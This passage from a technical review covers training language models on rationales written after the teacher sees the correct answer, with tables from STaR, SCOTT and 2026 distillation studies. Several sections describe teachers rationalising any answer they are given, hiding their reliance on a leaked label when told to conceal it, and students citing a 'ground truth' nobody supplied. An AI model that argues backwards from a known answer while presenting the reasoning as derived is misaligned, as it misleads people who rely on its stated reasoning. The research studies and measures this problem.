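Showing the label saves a lot of sampling. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, selected 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between an eighth and half of the time. The model reached the correct answer on 30% of attempts when it saw only the problem and 98% when its prompt included a full correct solution, which reduces the average number of attempts per accepted rationale from more than three to about one. But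 in 2026 experiments on mathematics and programming, models trained on such rationales did much worse than models trained on rationales generated without access to the answer, even though both kinds of rationale ended in correct answers.

### How STaR used the gold label

The best-known version of the fix is part of STaR, the self-training method that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. Each round of training has four steps.

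1. The current model attempts every problem without the gold label, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. For each problem it got wrong, the model sees the question again with the correct answer marked, and writes a new rationale.
3. A program discards every rationale from either step that doesn't end in the gold label.
4. The researchers remove the hints and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on what is left.

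The fine-tuned model then starts the next round. In a worked example for the second step, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the word "CORRECT" follows the option "grocery cart". The rationale below it gives reasons for choosing the cart without mentioning the mark.

The table compares STaR with and without the second step, starting from GPT-J, a weak 6-billion-parameter model.

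| Task | Blind rationales only | With answer-conditioned rationales added |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday multiple-choice questions) | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1% | 10.7% |

With answer hints, the final training set covered 86.7% of the CommonsenseQA problems, compared with 69.7% without them. Half of the increase came from answer-conditioned rationales and half from problems the model had learned to solve without seeing the answer. The GSM8K result is weak evidence either way, because answer-conditioned rationales covered only 0.5% of the training problems. The gain was about eight test questions, and the run with hints also had ten more rounds.

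Hints helped most clearly with addition. One round with hints raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. The model then learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without hints it had to master each length before making progress on the next. Addition may suit the method unusually well because each line of the written working contains digits of the sum, so knowing the sum helps the model write the same working that a solver who hasn't seen the answer should write.

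*SCOTT*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), was an early version with a larger teacher. The teacher had 20 billion parameters and the student had 3 billion. The prompt gave the teacher the correct answer to every question and had it write only the reason, so an answer filter would have had nothing to check.

In a sample of 100 rationales that GPT-3 produced this way, 42% added no new information and 37% didn't justify the answer. When asked why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes alone, for example, GPT-3 just repeated that the cat can't. Wang and colleagues therefore made their teacher favour words that were more likely when the prompt contained the correct answer than when it contained a wrong one. On a set of yes-or-no questions, human readers then judged that 63% of the rationales supported the answer, up from 48%. However, students trained on the improved rationales were no more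 accurate, scoring 60.6% compared with 61.5% for students trained on the ordinary ones.

The researchers also had the teacher justify wrong answers, so that they could train the student to base its answer on its reasoning. In one example, the teacher wrote that the European wildcat doesn't prey on black-tailed jackrabbits when justifying "no", and that it does when justifying "yes". If a teacher can argue fluently for either answer, its rationale is little evidence that the answer in its prompt is correct.

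### Filtering for an answer and prompting with it

As shown earlier, filtering blind attempts gives the teacher's own distribution conditional on success, P(r | x)/a, where a is the acceptance rate. A prompt that contains the gold label y gives a different distribution:

Q(r) = P(r | x, with y in the prompt and a request to reach it).

A teacher shown the answer samples rationales from its prediction of what text would follow such a prompt. This distribution need not match P(r | x)/a, the one produced by filtering rationales written without the answer. A rationale that the teacher would almost never write without seeing the answer can become the most common one when it does. The difference is easy to miss because researchers often write both distributions as p(r | x, y).

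In the sticker problem, Mia buys 3 packs of 6 stickers and gives half away, and the gold label is 9. The last column of this table gives invented figures for a teacher that was given this answer.

| Rationale | Blind attempts | Blind attempts that pass | Attempts with 9 in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies, then halves | 30% | 75% | 35% |
| Adds 3 and 6 | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Starts from 9 and checks it | almost 0% | almost 0% | 60% |
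| Misses the gold label | 60% | – | 0% |

A rationale of the third kind might read: "Twice 9 is 18, and 3 packs of 6 make 18, so Mia keeps 9." Every statement is true, so even a judge that checks each step would find no error. But a student that learns to begin this way has to guess on a new problem, because it doesn't know which number to double.

When a model trains on its own rationales, the mismatch determines how far the lower bound from the missing-data argument falls below the true log P(y | x). The gap is

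Σ Q(r) log [Q(r) / (P(r | x)/a)], summed over rationales that end in y.

This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if Q is the filtered blind distribution. It grows without limit as Q gives weight to rationales the model would almost never write blind.

In principle, developers could correct the mismatch by weighting each answer-conditioned rationale by P(r | x)/Q(r), but for rationales thousands of tokens long, these weights vary so much that a few examples would dominate training. *LeAct* (2026) describes a rougher correction, in which a model receives a summary of an expert's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes several explanations of why that strategy is best. The developers then score each explanation in the forward direction, from the situation to the expert's action, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

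### An experiment that changed only the prompt

The most careful test of answer-conditioning so far comes from *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a strong small reasoning model, as both teacher and student. The model attempted each mathematics problem twice with a prompt containing only the problem, and twice with a prompt that added the gold label and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept the first correct rationale under each prompt, and 935 problems had a correct rationale under both.

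They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the 935 answer-blind rationales and another on the 935 answer-conditioned ones, with the same settings. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
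| AIME 2024–2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on its own blind rationales therefore barely changed that score, and nearly the whole gap comes from the model losing skills it already had. There was no gap on the easiest MATH-500 problems and a gap of about 20 points on the two hardest levels. The AIME test has only 60 problems, but the gap there was between 26 and 29 points in all three runs.

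The answer-conditioned rationales were also shorter, with a median of 18,200 characters compared with 24,700 for the blind ones. To test whether length caused the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned partner, kept the correct answer and trained another copy. That copy scored 95.0%, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

Kim and colleagues had found a similar loss in March. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. It scored 90.9% after training on 800 rationales it had written without seeing a solution, and 65.5% after training on 800 it had written after being shown a correct one. They attributed the drop to a lack of expressed doubt. In their earlier comparison on 100 problems, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" appeared about 180 times in an average attempt without the solution, but only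 9 times when the prompt contained it. Their training experiment can't separate the effect of doubt from that of length, because the rationales written without a solution averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000.

### Stating the answer early

Lee and colleagues measured the answer-first rate, which is how often a rationale mentions the final answer within the first 20% of its reasoning. It was 26.6% for the blind rationales and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The measure is crude because a blind rationale may also mention the answer early, either because the model solves an easy problem quickly and spends the rest of the rationale checking, or because the right number appears by chance. Still, the median first mention came 59% of the way through the reasoning in the blind rationales and 30% of the way through in the answer-conditioned ones.

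The student trained on answer-conditioned rationales also learned to state its answer early. On MATH-500, where no prompt contained an answer, it did so in 48.7% of solutions, compared with 36.5% for the blind-trained model. On problems that both models and the original solved, the rates were 45.2% and 35.8%. Part of this difference comes from solution length, because "early" meant the first 20% of a solution, which is more text in a longer one. When the cutoff was a fixed number of characters instead, the gap on matched problems shrank to between 2 and 4 points.

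The answer-conditioned student stated its final answer early in 74% of its wrong solutions, which is consistent with it committing to a guess and then arguing for it. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) describes similar behaviour in models that can see a reference solution. These models reach the correct answer more often, but in some of their correct responses they use conclusions from the reference without deriving or checking them.

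In the July experiment, the answer-conditioned student produced no usable answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind-trained student. On problems where both gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points behind. Its solutions were also about 29% longer on average, although it had trained on shorter ones. According to the researchers, it keeps writing without reaching an answer because it never practised finding an unknown one.

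### The request matters more than the answer

The prompt for answer-conditioned rationales contained both the gold label and a request to reason towards it. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues kept the label and changed the request.

| Request to the teacher | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the given answer | 78.9% |
| Derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7% |
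| Neutral request, "final-check" version | 93.7% |
| Neutral request, "out-of-band" version | 94.3% |
| No answer in the prompt | 95.1% |

Most of the loss came from asking the teacher to justify the answer. Telling it to derive the answer first recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 points and reduced the answer-first rate to 36.0%. The neutral requests left a gap of about a point, but this may be an underestimate because the researchers trained those students with a slightly different memory-saving technique. A blind-trained student that used the same technique scored 96.2% in its one run, which puts the remaining loss from having the answer in the prompt at about 2 points.

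Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, take the stricter view that a teacher should ideally not see the answer at all. They consider a short final answer especially risky because it gives the teacher no steps to follow, so the teacher invents a derivation that reaches it. In their on-policy distillation experiments, a teacher with access to the correct answer raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student on four tasks from 21.2% to about 22.6%. The gain was small, but accuracy did not collapse, perhaps because the teacher only scored the student's text and wrote no rationales for it to copy.

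### Which rationales do the damage

If early answers are the problem, the rationales that contain them should cause most of the harm. Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that stated the answer in the first 20% of the reasoning and 497 that didn't, then trained a student on each group. Early answers are more common on some problems than others, even in blind rationales, so the researchers also trained two students on the blind rationales for the same two sets of problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run.

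| Training rationales | Problems with an early answer | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Answer-conditioned | 64.2% | 86.2% |

Showing the teacher the answer lowered scores by 29.8 points on the first set of problems and 8.6 on the second. The difference between these losses was 21.2 points, and it averaged 16.9 over three runs. Discarding rationales that give the answer early therefore only partly fixes the problem, because the remaining ones still do some harm.

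The researchers then deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each of the 438 rationales. The median deleted line was 302 characters long, about 1.4% of the rationale. A student trained on the edited rationales scored 88.8%, which recovers 24.6 of the 29.8 points.

This is strong evidence that the early statement itself causes much of the damage. The exact figure is less certain because the comparison run was the worst of three. The other two students trained on the unedited rationales scored 71.8% and 66.0%. A 300-character line can also contain more than the answer, such as a plan for justifying it.

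### Other models, other teachers and code

Lee and colleagues repeated the main experiment on seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own rationales. For each model, they calculated how much its answer-first rate rose when the prompt included the answer and an instruction to reason towards it. This calculation requires only a small sample of rationales and no training.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Gap |
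|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
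| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

The rise in the answer-first rate has a correlation of 0.96 with the gap. For four of the models, the researchers predicted the gap before evaluating the trained students. They predicted gaps of 24.4, 17.4, 10.1 and 7.5 points, and observed gaps of 29.8, 17.6, 12.2 and 8.8.

These are good predictions from a simple measure, though all four were too low. With eight models, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.79 to 0.99. The researchers left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had by far the largest rise in the answer-first rate. Both of its trained versions scored under 5%, mostly because their output rambled until they ran out of tokens, so the model couldn't be used to test the prediction.

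The damage also occurs when the teacher and student are different models. Relative to blind training, Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points with rationales from Nemotron-8B and 10.2 points with rationales from GLM-Z1-9B. Results for a smaller student were less stable. Qwen3-1.7B lost an average of 6.9 points when it learned from Qwen3-8B, but the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points.

For programming, the gold label was a complete reference solution, and a rationale passed if its code passed the tests. Students trained on 379 answer-conditioned rationales scored 58.8% on MBPP+, a programming benchmark, compared with 68.3% for students trained on blind ones. On another benchmark, HumanEval+, the scores were 63.6% and 72.8%, but that gap is only 1.6 standard errors. About 13% of the answer-conditioned rationales copied a fragment of the reference solution early on, compared with 1.3%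 of the blind ones. As with mathematics, a length control ruled out length as the main cause of the lower scores.

### Why STaR's results looked better

The apparent conflict with STaR arises partly because the two studies compared different things. STaR added answer-conditioned rationales for problems that would otherwise have had none. The main experiment in 2026 replaced a good blind rationale with an answer-conditioned one for the same problem. An answer-conditioned rationale can be better than none but worse than one the model found without seeing the answer.

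To test hints as STaR uses them, Lee and colleagues trained one student only on correct rationales that the teacher wrote without seeing the answer. They trained another on the same rationales plus ones the teacher wrote after seeing the answer, for the problems it had failed without it.

| Model | Share of answer-conditioned rationales | Blind only | With rescued problems | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
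| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 95.2% | 91.2% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 27.6% | 92.2% | 90.7% | 1.5 |

Rescuing the failed problems did more harm than good in both cases. For Qwen3-8B, the loss was smaller than the 7.4 points predicted by taking 45.8% of the main experiment's 16.2 points. The rescued problems may have taught the model something new that offset part of the damage. In STaR's CommonsenseQA run, only about a tenth of the covered problems had answer-conditioned rationales, so any harm would probably have been smaller.

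The strength of the base model also matters. GPT-J solved only about 3% of GSM8K problems when given a few worked examples, so it had little reasoning ability to lose, and it could learn the format and some relevant facts from almost any rationale. Qwen3-8B could already search for an answer and check it, and training on answer-conditioned rationales disrupted that ability.

In the July study, answer-conditioned training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH-500 score from 79.6% to 82.4%, which makes it look like an intermediate case. Much of this apparent improvement may come from better formatting or a better fit with the study's test settings rather than better reasoning, because Kim and colleagues measured 92.2% for the same model before training.

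The type of task may explain the rest. Lee and colleagues found no clear difference between their students on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The answer-blind student scored 37.6% on GPQA-Diamond and 54.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the answer-conditioned student scored 40.2% and 54.0%. This is only indirect evidence about CommonsenseQA, because both students had trained on mathematics. The damage didn't spread to these multiple-choice tests, but training on answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions could still do harm.

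*Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization*, by a different group (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025), provides more direct evidence. It compared STaR, blind rejection sampling and a method that shows the model the gold label for every problem. An early version of the paper used multiple-choice questions, and a later one trained models to predict the scores people had given to chatbot responses and summaries. Always showing the label did best in both versions. In the later one, it had the highest accuracy in 22 of 25 comparisons on one dataset and 15 of 20 on the other.

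Some of these gains are very large. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly predicted people's ratings of summary accuracy 8.5% of the time before training, 10.4% after blind rejection sampling and 71.4% after training with the label shown. With accuracy this low, the untrained model was probably using the scale differently from the raters. Blind filtering keeps only the cases where the model happens to agree with them, while showing the label exposes the student to the full range of their scores. The students may therefore have learned the raters' scale more than they learned to reason better. Lee, Kveton and colleagues left mathematics for future work.

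### Problems that have no blind solution

Qwen3-8B had also solved all 935 problems in the July experiment without seeing the answers, so developers wouldn't have needed to show it the answers. On problems that a teacher can't solve, answer-conditioned rationales could be worse, because the teacher has no real derivation. They could also be more valuable, because the student has the most to learn from those problems.

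In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) used 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 32 times each. They gave the model a human solution to each problem and had it write a more detailed version. In some of these versions, the model forced a derivation to reach a result it could already see. Ordinary fine-tuning on them made the student generalise worse.

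Mendes and colleagues then changed the training objective. They gave one copy of the original model the full human solution and another copy only the solution's intermediate results, which encouraged the second copy to jump from one result to the next. They trained the student to match the first copy's predictions and move away from the second's. In their experiments, this raised the chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts by up to 31%. Rationales written with access to a solution can therefore help on very hard problems, at least when training discourages the shortcuts they contain.

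A replication of the July experiment should include problems with a range of blind acceptance rates, down to zero. It should also vary the share of answer-conditioned rationales, since the main experiment used either none or only those, while developers often use them for a small part of a dataset. Most of the experiments had a model learn from itself or from one of similar size, so a teacher much stronger than its student would be closer to common practice. Students with no previous training in long reasoning would test whether the harm depends on having that skill to lose.

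The study also doesn't settle the multiple-choice question. A replication could do so by training on multiple-choice rationales as well as testing on them. Trying more wordings of the request would also help, because the wording mattered so much. Six of the eight models compared were trained only once, which may not be enough given how unstable the smallest student's results were.

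## Label leakage in the text, and attempts to hide it

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, deleting the line where the answer first appeared undid most of the damage from one group of rationales. But rationales that didn't state the answer until later also did some harm, and a search for sentences that give the answer away early would have missed them.

### Three forms of leakage

In the invented dataset of messages to a company, each message is labelled "complaint" or "not a complaint". One message reads "Third email about my parcel. Brilliant service." Its gold label is "complaint", and the teacher has seen that label.

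| Form of leakage | What the teacher might write |
|---|---|
| Stated label | The correct label is "complaint", which fits the sarcastic tone. |
| Outside fact | The customer wants a refund, so this is a complaint. |
| Steering | A third email suggests an unsolved problem and "brilliant" is sarcastic, so this is a complaint. |

Leakage is easiest to spot when a rationale states the label it was given. A student that copies this habit will cite a label that nobody has given it. A rationale can also rely on an outside fact, such as a refund that the message never mentions. A student that trains on many such rationales learns to invent whatever fact would settle the question.

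The steered rationale contains nothing wrong. A teacher that hadn't seen the label could have written the same words, and they would then be a good training example. The steering is visible only across many rationales. If the label had been "not a complaint", the same teacher might have read "brilliant service" as praise. Over thousands of messages, it picks whichever reading fits the label and leaves out doubts that a solver without the label would have raised. The student therefore practises finding evidence for a given conclusion, although it will have to reach its own conclusion on new messages.

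### Leakage from task priors

A base rate also carries information about labels and can leak in the same ways. Suppose developers tell the teacher that one message in ten is a complaint. The teacher then sees a message whose wording is three times as common in complaints as in other messages. The odds of a complaint start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%, so the teacher should answer "not a complaint".

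The teacher's rationale may include the prior ("complaints are rare here"), or it may omit the prior and play down the wording. When the developers then remove the base rate from the prompt and train the student, it learns either to write that complaints are rare in any inbox or to discount wording that favours a complaint by three to one. In an inbox where half the messages are complaints, that wording makes a complaint 75% likely, so both habits lead to the wrong answer.

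This does little harm if the student will only work on the same inbox, since it would learn the base rate from bare labels anyway. Priors that change from item to item are worse. Developers might give the teacher a separate rate for each department, say 80% for returns and 2% for careers, without telling the student which department received the message. A rate for a small batch can even reveal individual labels. A teacher told that exactly one of ten messages is a complaint can label the other nine once it finds the complaint.

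Guidelines and worked examples leave more visible traces in the text, such as "under rule 4" or "as in the second example". If the student will have access to a prior in use, the simplest protection is to keep that prior in its training prompt, as Singh and colleagues did with their worked examples. Measurements of how often base rates leak are hard to find.

### A student that cites a ground truth it can't see

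*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* measures the effect of leaving stated labels in the training data. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was given each patient's history and confirmed diagnosis. The researchers instructed it to leave any explicit use of the diagnosis until the end of its reasoning. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 18,388 of these rationales, giving it only the history in the prompt.

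One patient was an 18-year-old with weak facial muscles and slightly raised creatine kinase, a sign of muscle damage. After going through the symptoms, the teacher wrote "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", naming a rare muscle disease. "Ground truth" is a common term for the recorded correct answer. For a second student, the researchers used a program to delete every such phrase from the rationales and changed nothing else.

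The test used 2,000 new cases covering 250 diseases that also appeared in the training data. In 33.9% of cases, the student trained on unedited rationales named a disease as the ground truth, although its prompt contained no diagnosis. The disease it named was wrong in 89.1% of those cases, and it gave that wrong disease as its final diagnosis 74.5% of the time.

| Model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
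| Student before training, answering without reasoning | 6.9% |
| Teacher, without the diagnosis | 15.5% |
| Student trained on unedited rationales | 17.2% |
| Student trained on edited rationales | 19.6% |

Deleting the phrases raised accuracy by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 4.3. Only the student trained on edited rationales clearly beat the teacher; the other student's lead could easily be chance. All these scores are low. A keyword search that returned the diagnosis of the most similar training case was right 39.4% of the time, twice as often as the best model.

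The next table splits the test cases by what the student trained on unedited rationales wrote about the ground truth.

| Ground-truth phrase | Cases | Unedited | Edited | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% | 17.9% |
| Names the right disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Names a wrong disease | 604 | 2.6% | 10.6% | 9.6% |

The edit gained about 48 correct diagnoses where the phrase had been wrong and 19 where there had been no phrase, and lost 20 where the phrase had been right. The researchers describe the drop from 20.5% to 2.6% as a collapse of 18 points, but much of that gap comes from the cases themselves, since the other two models also did badly on them. Comparing the two students on the same 604 cases suggests that a false ground truth lowered accuracy by about 8 points. The loss on the 74 cases is hard to interpret because the researchers selected those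 cases by the unedited student's success in naming the disease, which was bound to make its score there look good.

The student trained on edited rationales also corrected itself less often, 0.15 times per case, compared with 0.83 for the student trained on unedited rationales and 0.28 for the teacher. It expressed uncertainty less than half as often as the other student. The researchers think the unedited rationales had taught the student to contradict its own claims about the ground truth. Removing those claims from the rationales removed this behavior, and may also have removed some useful doubt.

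The gains over the teacher were concentrated in diseases with many training cases. In the quarter of diseases with the fewest, the teacher scored slightly higher, at 14.8% against 13.3%. Each student comes from a single training run. The program searched for only one family of phrases, so 33.9% is a minimum. Neither student was trained on rationales written without seeing the diagnosis, so it remains unclear whether showing the teacher the diagnosis was worthwhile.

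### Measuring dependence on the answer

A phrase search finds only stated labels. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed three measures of how strongly a rationale depends on an answer that the teacher could see. A strong model prepared a polished response to each of 10,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. A teacher then saw the question and the response, and wrote reasoning that could lead from one to the other. In the formulas, x is the question, y is the answer (here the whole response, not a short label) and r is the rationale.

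**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the rationale:

Σ idf(w) · min(n_r(w), n_y(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_y(w).

Both sums run over the content words w that occur in the answer but not in the question. The counts n_r(w) and n_y(w) are how many times w occurs in the rationale and the answer, respectively, and the weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. The score is 1 if the rationale uses every such word as often as the answer does.

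**Trajectory anchoring** captures how much the answer helps a model to predict the rationale as it unfolds. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

average over positions t of [H(next token | x, r up to t) − H(next token | x, y, r up to t)].

The score is zero if giving the model the answer does not reduce its uncertainty about the next token. Scoring every token takes a lot of compute, so Peng and colleagues sampled five positions in each rationale.

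**Probabilistic anchoring** runs in the opposite direction, from the rationale to the answer. Let ℓ(y | x) be the average log-probability per token that a model assigns to the answer after reading only the question, and ℓ(y | x, r) the same average after it has also read the rationale. The score is the share of the model's initial surprise at the answer that the rationale removes:

[ℓ(y | x, r) − ℓ(y | x)] / [−ℓ(y | x)], with negative values counted as zero.

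If the average log-probability rises from −2 to −1.5, for example, the rationale has removed 0.5/2, or 25%, of the surprise.

A sound solution to the sticker problem makes the answer 9 almost certain, so a high probabilistic score isn't a fault in itself. The scores are meaningful only when compared with those of answer-blind rationales for the same questions. In Peng and colleagues' data, blind rationales removed about 0.3% of the surprise, while ordinary answer-conditioned ones removed 5.8%. Answer-conditioned rationales also scored about 14 times as high as blind ones on trajectory anchoring.

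### Telling the teacher to conceal the answer

One remedy is to tell the teacher not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that repeated this instruction three times, and another that added a threat of punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". The table compares both with a plain request to explain the answer and with their own method, in which the teacher writes a plan first. Higher scores mean greater dependence on the answer. The scores are rescaled, so they are comparable only within a column.

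| Request to the teacher | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Conceal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Conceal the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The bans slightly reduced the rationales' word overlap with the answer but raised trajectory anchoring by about 11%, meaning the text became easier to predict for a model that could see the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to the finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep it in mind to avoid it. They leave the search for such monitoring inside the model to future work. Vagueness could also explain the result, since a rationale that avoids naming its subject is vague, and vague text gets much easier to predict once the subject is known.

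The increase is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated the measurement with an 8-billion-parameter model instead of the 4-billion-parameter one, the threatening prompt raised trajectory anchoring by only 1.6%. An earlier measure, which they have since dropped, also seemed to show an increase, but most of it disappeared when they recalibrated the measure against blind rationales. When two judge models rated how answer-driven 500 rationales looked, one rated the concealing prompt's rationales slightly more answer-driven than the plain prompt's, and the other slightly less. In all of these checks, the ban left most of the dependence in place.

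Instructions can still help. When Lee and colleagues asked a teacher to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end, their student recovered most of its lost accuracy. This may have worked better because the teacher was told what to do as well as what to hide. The tasks were also very different, since a short mathematical answer is easier to keep out of a derivation than the contents of a whole response.

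### Writing a plan first

Peng and colleagues' alternative is structural skeleton-guided reasoning. The teacher first writes a skeleton, a numbered plan of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation or backtracking, followed by a short description of the action without its result. For example, the teacher can write "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full rationale, with one paragraph for each step.

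The teacher can see the answer during both stages, but the skeleton is meant to make it rely less on that answer. All three anchoring scores fell by 22% to 30% compared with the plain request, though trajectory anchoring was still about ten times as high as in blind rationales.

Models sometimes left out tags or put results into the skeleton. To make the method more reliable, the researchers fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter teacher on examples of good skeletons and rationales, then had it generate 100,000 new examples. The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B after training on each kind of data. Arena-Hard tests open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps following instructions over a long conversation.

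| Training rationales | Arena-Hard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Explain the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Conceal the answer, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, by fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Concealment raised scores slightly on single requests but lowered them by five points on long conversations. The skeleton improved every score. Writing the whole skeleton before the reasoning seems to matter most. When the fine-tuned version mixed skeleton steps with the reasoning instead, its Arena-Hard score dropped from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 from the plain request.

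None of the methods kept Qwen3-8B's ability at competition mathematics. Leakage may not be the main reason, because the training questions contained little mathematics of that kind. Training a student on answer-blind rationales for the same questions would have helped separate the two causes.

Peng and colleagues did compare their methods with blind rationales on Arena-Hard, using 16,000 questions. Training on one blind rationale per question gave a score of 45.2, and training on the best of three gave 46.7. Training on rationales from the plain request to explain the answer gave 44.0, compared with 48.2 for the prompted skeleton and 55.1 for the fine-tuned skeleton teacher. This suggests that on open-ended requests, a teacher that sees a good answer can produce better training data than one that doesn't, provided it plans first. However, the researchers built the fine-tuned teacher's examples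 from a stronger model's reasoning, so part of the 55.1 may be due to that reasoning rather than to the skeletons.

### Filters in working pipelines

*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trains models to assign standard codes to descriptions of software flaws and cyberattacks. Software weaknesses alone have 944 codes, so a model may never find the rare ones unaided. The main training method is reinforcement learning. When none of the model's eight attempts at an item earns full marks, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the correct code, sometimes with its official description, and writes four short rationales. At most one enters the training data, paired with the original prompt.

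The prompt for these rationales lists the codes under the heading "ground truth labels", then forbids the teacher to use phrases such as "ground truth" or "given the answer". Each rationale that ends in the correct code then has to pass several checks:

- It contains none of a list of phrases that refer to a supplied label or reference.
- Its reasoning is at least 100 characters long and doesn't repeat itself.
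- It shares a minimum of vocabulary with the task and the official description of the code.
- A small text classifier rates it as more likely good than bad.

To train the classifier, Alam and colleagues had a judge model label rationales with correct codes as good or bad. A rationale was bad if it implied access to the answer, quoted or paraphrased the supplied reference text, or invented details that weren't in the question, such as malware names. Other grounds included reasoning that supported a different code from the one it ended in. On validation data, the classifier rejected 16% of the good rationales and accepted 1,206 of the 6,400 bad ones (19%). Of the bad rationales it accepted, 738 were leaks. One, which argued for a code for malware that hides in a computer's boot process, began its conclusion with "Considering the provided techniques", which implies that the model had been given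 techniques to consider. In the full pipeline, the phrase list removes some leaks before they reach the classifier.

A phrase list catches only the wordings that somebody thought of. The classifier generalises further, but it isn't given the question, so it can't check whether a malware name came from there. The vocabulary check does use the question, but it also counts overlap with the official description of the code, so a teacher can pass it by paraphrasing that description instead of the incident report. A steered rationale can pass every check, because it may contain no suspicious phrase and no invented fact.

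The filters still seem worth having. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Alam and colleagues compared average scores on 12 cybersecurity benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 56.0 |
| With the correct codes added, no rationales | 57.8 |
| With unfiltered answer-conditioned rationales added | 57.8 |
| With filtered answer-conditioned rationales added | 60.2 |

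Without the filters, training on the rationales worked no better than training on the codes alone. The differences are small and each row comes from one training run, but they are consistent with the rare-disease result, where cleaning the rationales also improved performance by about two points.

Another approach is to keep the label away from the model that writes the text. *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this to teach models to check their own work and try again. The model makes 64 attempts at each question and writes four reflections on each attempt, each ending in a verdict on whether the attempt is correct. When it reflects, the model sees the question and the attempt but not the recorded answer. A program keeps the reflections whose verdicts are right and joins several attempts and reflections into one long rationale, with phrases such as "Let me reconsider"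 in between. The last attempt is always correct.

The model never saw the label, so its reflections cannot quote it. But the label still affects how the data is selected and arranged. A verdict has only two possible values, so lucky guesses pass easily, as in other two-label tasks. Every verdict in a finished rationale is right, and the text always stops at a correct attempt. A student could learn from this to trust its verdicts and to assume that any attempt it stops at is correct. Sprague and colleagues accept such flaws because they use the data only to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which then penalises wrong final answers.

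### Testing a sample for leakage

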